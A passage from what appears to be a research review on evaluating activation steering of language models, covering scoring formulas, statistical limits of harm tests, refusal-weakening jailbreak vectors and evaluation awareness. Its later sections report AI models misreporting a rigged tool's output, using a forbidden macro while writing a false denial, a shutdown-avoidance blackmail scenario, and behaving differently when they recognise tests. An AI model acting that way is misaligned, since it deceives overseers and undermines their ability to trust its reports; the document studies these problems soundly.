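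These verdicts depend heavily on the thresholds, which Ding and colleagues chose by inspecting results on development data. On Llama 2 7B, the difference of means raised the probability of the refusal answer from 0.65 to 0.77, which is well above the required level, but the increase was smaller than required. A model that started above 0.85 could never pass, because its probability could not rise by the required amount.

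The Base64 test is harder to interpret. In all eight combinations, the probability of the target answer was between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two options would give. The models are fairly small and may have been unable to decode the question. In that case no steering method could pass, and the benchmark doesn't detect this because it compares each method with its own score on ordinary prompts. The unsteered models' scores on the encoded questions would have shown whether they could decode them.

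Dividing the score under a changed prompt by the score under the ordinary prompt also rewards weak methods. The difference of means scored 0.48 under Base64 on both Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B. It passed on Gemma, where it kept 83% of its ordinary score of 0.58, but failed on Llama, where it kept 64% of 0.75. The only pass in the table for robustness therefore went to the method with the lower ordinary score. A better measure would divide the gain over the unsteered model under the changed prompt by the gain under the ordinary prompt, as SteerScope does across languages.

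The milder changes had mixed effects. Assigning a role to Llama 2 13B raised the probability of the refusal answer from 0.75 to 0.86 with the difference of means, but lowered it on Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.66 to 0.61. (The refusal results are also safer to use than those for hallucination. Llama 2 7B's scores on ordinary hallucination questions are identical to its corrigibility scores for every method, which is probably a copying error.)

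### One setting or a curve?

Testing a method at a single setting can make it look better or worse than it is. FaithSteer-BENCH's calibration rule is based only on the target behaviour, so it may select a very harmful strength. On Llama 2 7B, the rule selected a strength of 20 for a vector built from principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Averaged over the eight behaviours, steering at that strength cut accuracy by 20 points on a reading test and 14 on MMLU. It also lowered the probability of the refusal answer from 0.65 to 0.60, because the same strength had to be used for all eight behaviours. A weaker setting might have done less damage, but the benchmark can't be used to check this, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that one setting doesn't capture the full trade-off.

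The same uncertainty affects *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026). It tested Auto Steer, a feature-steering method from the interpretability company Goodfire, on two Llama models:

| | Llama 8B, control | Llama 8B, Auto Steer | Llama 70B, control | Llama 70B, Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 46% | 87% | 73% |
| Coherence score | 4.62 | 2.24 | 4.94 | 3.89 |

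Auto Steer did change the target behaviours. Prompting changed them modestly while keeping performance at the control's level, and Sprejer and colleagues judged it the best overall balance for practical use. *Mind the coherence gap*, an earlier evaluation on the Alignment Forum, had also identified coherence as Auto Steer's main weakness. Auto Steer's losses are large enough to rule out the tested configuration for most purposes. But they don't show how much of the behavioural change would remain at a strength that lowered accuracy by only two or three points. Sprejer and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off is fundamental or depends on the settings.

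A curve avoids this problem, but the best of 14 strengths will look good partly by luck, and an evaluator who reports it has tuned the method on the test. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own work, where they chose the strength on the same prompts they used for scoring. A curve also shows little about what happens when the prompts change, unless the evaluator draws a new one for each change.

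It is therefore better to choose a method from its curves and to decide whether to deploy it from its results at a fixed setting. An evaluator can first draw the curves on development data, then choose a strength by looking at the target and the side effects together, and finally test that strength unchanged on fresh questions, other languages and attacks. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes systematic guidance on choosing the strength for different behaviours as limited. It cites one method that preserved the model's abilities at strengths below 50, but that number can't be applied to a method that uses a different scale.

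A practical rule is to set a limit on damage, such as a two-point loss on ability tests, before looking at the target scores, and then compare the strongest effect each method achieves within that limit. The limit should cover both the ability tests and the related behaviour most at risk, such as accepting valid corrections.

### When a falling score means broken text

Curves also help prevent a mistake that is easy to make when testing only a single strong setting. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector from one narrow task would make a model misbehave on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B to write insecure code, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompts, and steered the original model with the difference. An LLM judge rated the answers to 313 harmful requests,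 and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was both harmful and reasonably coherent (above 50 out of 100).

At a steering strength of 1, one answer (0.32%) was misaligned. The rate was 37.38% at a strength of 2.5, then fell to 12.78% at 3 and to zero at 5.

Average coherence fell from 94 at a steering strength of 1 to 4 at a strength of 5, where only four of the 313 answers passed the coherence threshold. Even if all four had been harmful, the misalignment rate could not have exceeded 1.3%, so the low rate at that strength does not show that the model had become safe again. A study that tried only strengths of 1 and 5 would have found almost no misalignment at either and missed the peak between them.

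Steering meant to reduce a behaviour can also appear to work when it has only made the answers incoherent, since gibberish scores low on sycophancy, for example. Reporting the share of coherent answers beside the main score reveals this. Excluding incoherent answers from the score is not enough, because at high strengths too few coherent answers remain for an adequate sample.

One explanation for the breakdown is that adding a large vector changes the length of the activation and pushes it outside its normal range. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* reviews this argument and the case for rotation, which keeps the length fixed. Rotation has improved steering on several benchmarks, but the one rotation method in SteerScope barely worked. At its selected strength, it raised concept expression by 0.08 points on the smaller Gemma model and 0.03 on the larger, where a control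 vector built from randomly split examples did equally well. Keeping the length fixed is evidently not enough to make strong steering useful.

### Whether more of a vector means more of the same

All these comparisons assume that increasing the strength gives more of one effect until the text breaks down. Hewitt's four-task vector is a counterexample, because each strength produces only its own task, such as writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt found the vector by gradient descent, rewarding the desired answers while limiting the KL divergence. Doubling such a vector could replace one behaviour with another.

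Nobody has shown that ordinary steering vectors do this. Ong and colleagues found little curvature, which suggests that the effects of the vectors they tested usually grow steadily while the text stays coherent. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave this way, but sees no reason to consider a difference of means more natural than a trained vector, and argues that trained vectors work better. Since the better-performing methods in SteerScope are mostly trained, the possibility is worth checking where that is easy.

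Interpolating between two strengths, as Heyman and Vandeputte do, is reasonable when the strengths are close together but risky when they are far apart. Side-effect results apply only to the strength at which they were measured, so a developer who halves the strength because the model failed a jailbreak test needs to repeat the tests it had already passed.

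## How combining scores changes the verdict

Even at a well-chosen intervention strength, an evaluator has several scores to weigh for each method. For example, attack success may have risen while fluency fell slightly and exam scores stayed the same. Benchmarks usually combine such scores with a formula, and the choice of formula can change which method ranks first on the same results.

### One comparison, three verdicts

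SteerScope has eleven side-effect metrics, and Yang and colleagues combine them with an equal-weight mean. For each metric, they compute the loss relative to the unsteered model:

d = (unsteered score − steered score) / length of the metric's scale

Where a lower score is better, as with attack success, they reverse the subtraction, so a positive d always means damage. The length is 2 for relevance and fluency, which the judge scores from 0 to 2, and 1 for the other nine metrics. They average each d over the concepts and then compute

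composite = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

A composite of 0.10 means that the metrics worsened by an average of a tenth of their scales. A fall in fluency from 1.8 to 1.6 gives d = 0.1, and so does a rise in attack success from 5% to 15%. The formula therefore counts a slight drop in fluency and a tripling of harmful answers as equal losses.

Suppose two hypothetical interventions, A and B, are each judged on eleven scores. A raises attack success by 0.44 and leaves the other ten scores unchanged, so a model that answered 5% of harmful requests would answer 49%. B makes all eleven scores worse by 0.05.

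| Rule | A | B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.44 / 11 = 0.04 | 0.05 | A |
| Root mean square | √(0.44² / 11) = 0.133 | 0.05 | B |
| Safety gate: attack success may rise by at most 0.10 | rejected | accepted | B |

The mean spreads A's one failure over eleven metrics, ten of which have nothing to do with it. The root mean square, which SteeringSafety uses for entanglement, gives a large change more weight than many small ones. A gate considers one score and ignores the rest. (The harmonic mean in AxBench behaves partly like a gate, because a single zero makes the whole score zero.)

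Gates cannot rank the methods that pass, and a tiny difference near the threshold decides whether a method passes. SteerScope tests each concept's vector on 20 harmful prompts, so one answer changes the result by 0.05. With a gate at 0.10, a vector that caused two extra harmful answers would pass and one that caused three would fail. Anyone using a gate on a single vector, as FaithSteer-BENCH does with its three requirements, needs far more than 20 prompts.

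### Gains that cancel losses

Suppose A also raised all five of SteerScope's ability scores by 0.08. Its mean would fall from 0.04 to 0.004, which looks like almost no damage, although the model would still answer nearly half of the harmful requests. Its root mean square would rise from 0.133 to 0.143, because the higher ability scores count as further disturbance.

Setting every gain to zero before squaring would avoid both problems, and A would score 0.133 with or without the improvements. But this works only for scores where people agree on which direction is better. SteeringSafety also measures whether a model's political answers move left or right, and any movement there can reasonably count as a side effect. For the other scores the choice matters more, because some side effects are improvements. For example, Siu and colleagues found that jailbreaking Llama and Qwen with DIM made them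 less likely to change the meaning of a user's opinion when rephrasing it.

Scores are most likely to cancel out when steering tends to push them in opposite directions, as it does with two of the scores in SteerScope. A vector that makes a model more willing to answer will usually raise attack success and lower false refusals. On Llama 3 8B, Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector raised attack success by 36.5 points and lowered false refusals by two. If the other nine scores had not changed, the composite would have been (0.365 − 0.02) / 11, or about 0.03. Gibberish could have a similar effect. It is neither harmful nor a refusal, so two of the eleven metrics might improve as the model's output became incoherent.

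A composite also doesn't show which metrics got worse. On Gemma 2 9B, all-layer imitation had a composite of 0.12. In the English part of the language tests, which used the same rule for choosing the strength, it lowered relevance by 10% of the scale and fluency by 5%, so the other nine metrics must have worsened by roughly 13% on average. AxBench measures only relevance and fluency, which helps explain why imitation beat prompting there but not in SteerScope.

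### Ratios that reward weak methods

Siu and colleagues also divide effectiveness by entanglement, to show how much of the intended change a method delivers per unit of side effect. For jailbreaking, ACE and DIM had ratios between 4.5 and 9.4. For bias, LAT had ratios above 7 on Gemma and Qwen because it had few side effects, though Siu and colleagues note that its effectiveness was low. Bias steering always closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score.

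The invented numbers below show how easily this happens:

| Method | Share of gap closed | Entanglement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.60 | 0.08 | 7.5 |
| Weak | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 8.0 |

The weak method ranks higher, even though its effect would be hard to notice. On SteeringSafety's 1,000-question test set for BBQ, a model that already answers 85% of the questions correctly would close 2% of the gap with three more correct answers. If entanglement were half a point instead of a quarter, the ratio would drop to 4, so tiny differences in either number can decide the ranking.

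The ratio also mixes units, since effectiveness is a share of the remaining gap while entanglement is an absolute change. The same five-point gain with the same side effects produces a ratio five times as high for a model that starts at 90% as for one that starts at 50%. Ratios are therefore a poor way to compare models or goals with different starting scores.

The ratios may still help compare methods on the same goal. LAT had the best ratio for bias on all three sizes of Qwen that Siu and colleagues tested, which seems unlikely to be chance. LAT could be more precise than the other methods or just consistently weaker, and the ratio can't distinguish between the two.

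A negative ratio means that the target got worse, because entanglement is a root mean square and cannot be negative. Siu and colleagues instead describe negative ratios as cases where entanglement increased more than the target improved. The target got worse when ACE steered Gemma against hallucination (−0.96) and when CAA steered Gemma and Qwen against bias. When two methods make the target equally worse, the ratio ranks the one with more entanglement higher. A method with an effectiveness of −0.05 and an entanglement of 0.02 has a ratio of −2.5, while one with the same effectiveness and five times the entanglement has a ratio of −0.5.

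The ratio also penalises improvements in behaviours other than the target. Siu and colleagues attribute PCA's leading ratio for hallucination on Llama, 1.71, partly to its improving some social behaviours. But their formula counts those improvements as entanglement, which lowers the ratio, so PCA led despite them. Siu and colleagues also plot effectiveness against entanglement, which avoids all of these problems except that improvements still count as entanglement.

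### How much the weights matter

Even with equal weights, the choice of tests affects the verdict. In SteerScope, attack success has a weight of one eleventh, or 9.1%, while social bias has twice that because BBQ supplies two scores. If an evaluator dropped any three of the tests that A leaves unchanged, A's mean would rise from 0.04 to 0.055 and B would win. Adding more such tests would lower the mean and make a serious failure count for less.

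B's weighted mean loss is 0.05 under any weights that add up to 1, because all of its losses are equal. A's is 0.44w, where w is the weight on attack success, so A has the lower mean only if w is below 0.05 / 0.44, or 11.4%. Equal weights give each metric 9.1%, so someone who gives attack success at least 1.3 times the average weight should choose B.

To check whether their main result was this fragile, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions and recomputed the composite for every method at every strength. They counted how often prompting remained undominated, meaning that no other method expressed the concept more clearly with a smaller composite loss. The second column estimates how many metrics effectively count, calculated from the distributions as one divided by the expected sum of the squared weights.

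| Random weights | Metrics that effectively count | Prompting undominated, Gemma 2 2B | Prompting undominated, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | about 9 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| All combinations equally likely | 6 | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Concentrated on a few metrics | about 3 | 88.61% | 92.07% |

The result does not depend on equal weighting, which is good evidence for the claim being tested. But the claim is modest, because a method that had almost no effect could also be undominated. The exercise doesn't cover the order of the other 22 methods or other ways of combining scores, such as the root mean square. In the last row, some other method beat prompting on both counts under 8 to 11% of the weightings. That row applies to an evaluator who cares mainly about two or three safety scores, and who needs the result for those scores more than the percentage.

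The rankings also depend on the metric. Yang and colleagues ranked the methods by how much they damaged each score, then computed the rank correlations between these rankings. Agreement was mixed on the 2B model and generally stronger on the 9B model. They suggest that the larger model can solve harder problems, which draw on several abilities at once, so one disturbance affects many tests. The smaller model may already fail such problems without steering, so steering can't lower its scores on them.

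False refusals were the exception on the larger model, correlating weakly or negatively with most of the other metrics. A method that ranks well on exam scores may therefore rank badly on false refusals, and no weighted average can represent both. Where the rankings agree, the weights matter less, and an average is a reasonable summary.

### What an average over inputs hides

SteerScope averages each of the eleven metrics over 50 or 500 concepts before its formula combines them. Yang and colleagues publish confidence intervals computed by resampling the concepts. These intervals measure the uncertainty in a method's average, not how much its vectors differ. A developer deploys one vector, which may be much worse than the average.

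Prompts vary in the same way. In Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, the researchers measured the effect of difference-of-means vectors on individual questions. They used 40 datasets of two-option questions with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they recorded how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the behaviour:

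m = logit(answer with the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

A logit is the model's raw score for a token before conversion into a probability. *Steerability* is the slope of the best-fitting line through the values of m. If steering works, the slope is positive. A question with a negative slope is *anti-steerable*, because adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

Suppose 60 questions have a slope of 1.0 and 40 have a slope of −0.5. The average is 0.40, the same as if all 100 had moved modestly in the right direction. Tan and colleagues found that steerability varied widely in every dataset, and that in several, almost half the questions were anti-steerable.

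A large anti-steerable share can mean that a vector is useless rather than harmful, because even if a vector did nothing, random variation would give about half of the questions a negative slope. But in some datasets with low steerability, including the one for myopia, the slopes formed two separate clusters. In some cases one cluster was negative, which is hard to explain as noise around zero.

The question format is part of the cause. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training examples so that the desired answer was equally often A and B, but the vectors still worked better when it was one particular letter, which was B for one corrigibility dataset and A for one about self-awareness. Some datasets showed a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". These biases explain much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language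 Models* (2026), which looks for further causes in the models' activations, also treats them as a partial explanation. The share of anti-steerable inputs might be smaller in written answers, which have no letters to favour, but Tan and colleagues did not test this.

Reporting how often steering helps and how often it hurts takes only one more number than reporting the net gain. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports both rates for a vector added to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At the chosen strength, steering helped on 10.2% of inputs and hurt on none. A vector that helped on 30.2% and hurt on 20% would have the same net gain, but a developer would have good reason to treat it differently.

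An average can also improve for the wrong reason. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues, compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. The aggregate metrics did not show this difference.

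Suppose a model completes a sentence with a stereotype 50% of the time, with its opposite 30% of the time and with something irrelevant 20% of the time. After steering, the shares are 50%, 45% and 5%. A score that counts anti-stereotyped answers rises by 15 points, although the model stereotypes people as often as before. Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning crowds activations into fewer directions, which would make unrelated behaviours harder to separate. Their workshop was devoted to small-scale methods, so the finding needs repeating on larger models. But most people use fine-tuned models, and it is worth reporting all three shares because doing so takes little effort.

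Even when an average score hardly changes, the model's behaviour may have changed a lot. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after interventions other than activation editing, including training on another model's reasoning. That training changed the score on a narcissism test by only 0.04. But the original model bluntly endorsed narcissistic statements, with some flattery mixed in, while the trained model analysed each prompt step by step. The test missed this difference because it scored only a single token. A description of the difference separated the two models' answers with an AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

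### Why evaluators still need a single score

Someone still has to weigh one result against another. A developer who chooses B over A has decided that a large rise in attack success is worse than eleven small losses, even if nobody writes the weights down. Stating a formula in advance lets others criticise that judgement. It also stops a researcher with eleven results from promoting whichever one favours the new method. Some steps need a single number anyway, such as searching 14 strengths for the best one. Yang and colleagues use AxBench's combined score for this.

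These are good reasons to compute a single score, but not to publish it alone. If the weights and the separate results are published too, readers can recompute the total with different weights or apply a gate. Yang and colleagues plot every metric separately, and Siu and colleagues give results for each model, method and dataset. An evaluator could also state the weight at which the verdict changes. For A and B that weight is 11.4%, and a developer who worries about jailbreaks could use it to choose B without running another test.

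## What the results can and cannot show about safety

Choosing between two interventions is easier than showing that either is safe to release. Ranking them requires only a difference in their results on the same tests, and the ranking can be correct even if both are unsafe. A safety claim also covers requests that nobody tested, and it is usually a claim that something does not happen.

Finding a harm is more conclusive than failing to find one. Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector sharply weakened Llama 3 8B's refusals, which disproves any claim that the vector has no side effects, however many other tests find no harm. Attributing a harm to steering requires a comparison with the unsteered model. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues sample the answers at random, so a single harmful answer after steering proves little, because the unsteered model may occasionally give one too. When tests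 find no harm, they show only that they found no change large enough for them to detect, and tests with few prompts can miss a large change.

### What a test with no failures rules out

If a steered model answers a share p of harmful requests, and an evaluator draws n requests independently, the probability of seeing no harmful answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence:

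p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 requests, 3/n is close enough.

| Requests, with no harmful answer | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of missing a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

Korznikov and colleagues found that random directions made Llama 3.1 8B comply with 4.6% of harmful requests on average. If a vector had exactly that effect, a test of 20 harmful requests would produce no compliant responses 39% of the time.

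Most evaluations test whether steering raised the rate at which a model answers harmful requests, and a small rise is hard to detect with few requests. If the unsteered model answers 5% of harmful requests, the difference between two independent runs of 100 requests has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a rise to 8% would look like noise. With 1,000 requests per run, the standard error is about one point. Giving both models the same requests and looking at those where the verdict changed makes the comparison more sensitive, because some requests are harder to refuse than others.

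All of this assumes independent requests, and benchmarks often reuse theirs. SteerScope gives each vector 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and covers 50 concepts, which makes 1,000 answers for every method and strength. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests. If Yang and colleagues drew on all of them, each request came up about ten times per setting, with a different vector each time. The effective number of requests is then roughly

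n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of times each request recurs and r is the correlation between its outcomes under different vectors. With n = 1,000 and m = 10, the effective number is 1,000 if r is 0, about 180 if r is 0.5, and 100 if the same requests fail whatever the vector. A clean result would leave open a rate of 0.3%, 1.6% or 3.0% respectively. SteerScope doesn't report r.

Even the best of these figures describes an average over vectors. Someone who deploys one of the 50 has only that vector's 20 requests as evidence, which give a bound of 14%. Someone who builds a new vector with the same method can draw on the 50 earlier vectors, but even if none of those was harmful, up to 5.8% of new ones could be. SteerScope's confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty. Yang and colleagues note that the intervals leave out the variation from retraining a vector or from generating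 and judging the answers again. The intervals also provide little information about how the model would handle harmful requests outside the benchmark.

### Small models, short conversations and few agents

More prompts of the same kind can't show how steering affects a different kind of model or a different kind of use. Most of the benchmarks use small models with public weights. SteerScope stops at 9 billion parameters and SteeringSafety at 8 billion. If side effects reliably shrank as models grew, these results would be a cautious guide to larger models, but the available comparisons point in different directions:

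| Intervention | What got worse | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusal direction | TruthfulQA | 4.6 points (Qwen 1.8B) | 1.4 points (Qwen 72B) |
| Auto Steer | Accuracy | 20 points (Llama 8B) | 14 points (Llama 70B) |
| Imitation, all layers | Average of SteerScope's eleven side-effect metrics | 11% of the scale (Gemma 2 2B) | 12% of the scale (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Steering against over-refusal | Safe answers under attack | 8 to 15 points (Llama 3.2 3B) | 19 to 30 points (Llama 3.1 8B) |

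The third row shows little change because two changes roughly cancel. In the English part of SteerScope's language tests, all-layer imitation lowered relevance by 24% of the scale on the 2B model and by only 10% on the 9B model. For the composites to be nearly equal, the other metrics, excluding fluency, must have worsened less on the smaller model (by about 10%, against 13% on the larger). These figures are rough because the two sets of scores come from different prompts. The larger model apparently lost more on the exam, bias and refusal tests, possibly because its scores on them were higher to begin with.

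Transfer to other languages mostly improved with model size. HyperSteer kept 57% of its combined gain on the 2B model and 76% on the 9B model, and FLAS rose from 43% to 70%, although ReFT-r1 fell from 66% to 61%. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size, because layer 20 is at a different relative depth in the two Gemma models, and the two Llama models in the last row come from different releases. This evidence doesn't justify extrapolating from a 9B model to a frontier model in either direction.

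A second gap is the length of the tests. SteerScope cuts answers to harmful requests off at 150 tokens, around a hundred words, so an answer that turned dangerous after that point could pass. Herbster and colleagues observe that nearly all steering evaluations use single prompts, and they ran one of the few tests that use conversations. A steered copy of a model played an assistant with a malicious system prompt, and an unsteered copy of the same model played the user. In the 20 scenarios of the honesty version, the assistant was hiding several aspects of a failure, and the user asked about one of them per turn for five turns. In the 40 conversations of the compassion version, a distressed user sought support over ten turns.

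Herbster and colleagues measured repetition by counting sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn and four-word sequences that the assistant had already used. Both counts rise as a conversation grows, so the researchers compared them with the counts from unsteered conversations. Uniform steering produced a great deal of repetition within answers and between them. The two selective methods produced much less and kept the target trait.

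The researchers chose all the steering strengths using single answers, and required each setting to keep at least 90% of the coherence the model had under a good prompt. Uniform steering met that standard, but the model still repeated itself in conversation. A reply can read well on its own and still be nearly the same as the previous one. The simulated user is a weak point, since a copy of the same model may tolerate repetition, or pick it up, more readily than a person would.

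The largest gap in the evidence is on agentic tasks, which Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes as ones in which the model runs in a loop and uses tools. Anthropic assessed the model on such tasks before release, but the steering benchmarks contain hardly anything comparable. Small side effects of steering could matter more in these tasks because they accumulate. If steering added a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, and nothing corrected the mistakes, a task of 100 steps would go wrong 63% of the time. A test of 100 questions could not reliably detect a one-percentage-point rise in the rate of serious mistakes.

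Tests without tools can also miss some of the ways agents fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which did not involve steering. The model had to do a calculation with a code tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. It reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer. Its response would be marked correct on an arithmetic test, but it would mislead a user who needed to know what the tool had returned.

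Tests of deliberate deception are also limited. In the *Among Us* games that Herbster and colleagues used, the rules require some players to lie, and in MASK the prompts pressure the model to lie. A vector that works in both might have no effect on a model that misleads its user unprompted. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the unsteered model was told not to use macros but used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not.

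### When the model recognises the test

A safety score assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Models sometimes recognise tests, which laboratories call evaluation awareness, and steering could alter this recognition along with the behaviour of interest. An invented example shows the size of the problem. Say a model answers 2% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 10% when it doesn't, and it recognises a quarter of the test prompts. Its measured rate is

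0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 10% = 8%

If a steering vector raised the share of tests the model recognizes to three quarters and changed nothing else, the measured rate of harm would be 4%. The evaluator would report that steering had halved the harm, but users would see no benefit because their requests are not tests.

A model can represent a prompt as a test without writing so, which means that reading its answers isn't enough to detect this awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such cases with natural language autoencoders. Each consists of two language models trained together, one that turns an activation into a short description and one that reconstructs the activation from the description. The researchers generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens of each answer and counted an answer as showing test awareness if any description referred to a test. In one scenario,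 where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model's written reasoning showed no suspicion.

On Opus 4.6, measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the written answers never mentioned a test. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The percentages are useful only for comparisons. One positive description out of 50 is enough to flag an answer, so an error rate of one description in a thousand would by itself flag about 5% of answers. The method can also miss awareness, since over the whole blackmail evaluation it detected less than the written answers openly expressed.

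Steering can change this measure. The researchers subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt saying the model was being tested, then added the resulting vectors at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical activation length. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose when they steered towards test awareness and fell when they steered away from it. This held even for exam questions where the written answers never mentioned a test.

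Steering also changed what the model represented as earning a reward. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would score points, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the points. The researchers edited the description of one activation so that "reward" became "penalty", converted the edit into a steering vector, and added it at that single token. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. Both experiments used vectors aimed at test awareness or reward. It is not known whether a vector for honesty or against sycophancy also shifts the model's representations of these, which matters to anyone who relies on a steered model's safety scores.

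There is some evidence that reducing a model's awareness of being tested would change its scores. In a review of Anthropic's system card, *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that suppressing the model's representations of test awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic offers two readings. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real deployment than it appears in tests. Or asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as cautious in real use and the steering removed a working safeguard. Mowshowitz suggests it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right.

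The effect was modest, and Anthropic still puts Opus 4.6's overall rate of misaligned behaviour about as low as its predecessor's in the card's summary. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment* argues that test awareness explains some, but not most, of that earlier model's improvement in safety scores, because the model also improved in situations it could not have distinguished from ordinary use.

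Based on that argument, an evaluator could run the steered and unsteered models on both the original version of a safety test and a more realistic one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made such versions of eleven evaluations by having Claude rewrite the prompts to look more like real requests. For example, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed level on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise. If steering cut harmful answers by ten points on the original prompts and by two on the realistic ones, recognition of the test would be a leading explanation for the other eight points.

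### Are the tests good enough to act on?

Developers never have complete evidence about a change to a model, and new system prompts and fine-tuning also have unknown side effects. On the optimistic view, steering can meet the same standard as those changes. Broad tests catch large and common side effects in a few hours of computing, developers can use forecasts such as Ong and colleagues' to decide where to test more prompts, and they can reduce the steering strength after release if problems appear. Google DeepMind's interpretability team is similarly practical about its own field. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

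A test that produces no harmful answers is some evidence that a steering vector is safe. An evaluator might start out thinking it equally likely that the vector is harmless or that it makes the model answer 5% of harmful requests. After 20 requests without a harmful answer, the probability of the 5% rate falls from 50% to 26%. After 100, it is below 1%.

Sceptics reply that this calculation works only if failures are spread evenly over the requests. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, random steering made Llama comply with 13% of requests about fraud and 0.1% of those about economic harm. A test of 100 requests about economic harm would show no failures nine times in ten. Attackers also don't choose requests at random. A test of 1,000 requests with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, someone who kept trying new requests of the same kind would have a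 95% chance of at least one success within 1,000 attempts. Forecasting doesn't answer this objection, because a forecast covers only behaviours that somebody has already thought to score. Even among those, the tenth that Ong and colleagues' forecast ranked highest contained fewer than a quarter of the largest side effects.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the failures that tests miss resemble the ones they find. They probably do for everyday side effects, such as wordier answers or a small loss of accuracy, so broad testing is a sound basis for releasing a steered model where mistakes do little harm. For failures that depend on a particular attack or topic, the refusal audits favour the sceptics. A developer can report that a model gave no harmful answer to 1,000 different single-turn requests at a stated steering strength. That result is useful, but it is far from enough to show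 that the model resists people who are trying to misuse it.

The optimistic plan also depends on noticing problems after release, which may be getting harder. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a growing concern at Anthropic and elsewhere that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch less as the model does more of its computation without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This judgement concerns monitoring, not steering, but it also bears on the checks for test awareness, which use a tool of the same kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoders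 produced false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which more training did not reduce.
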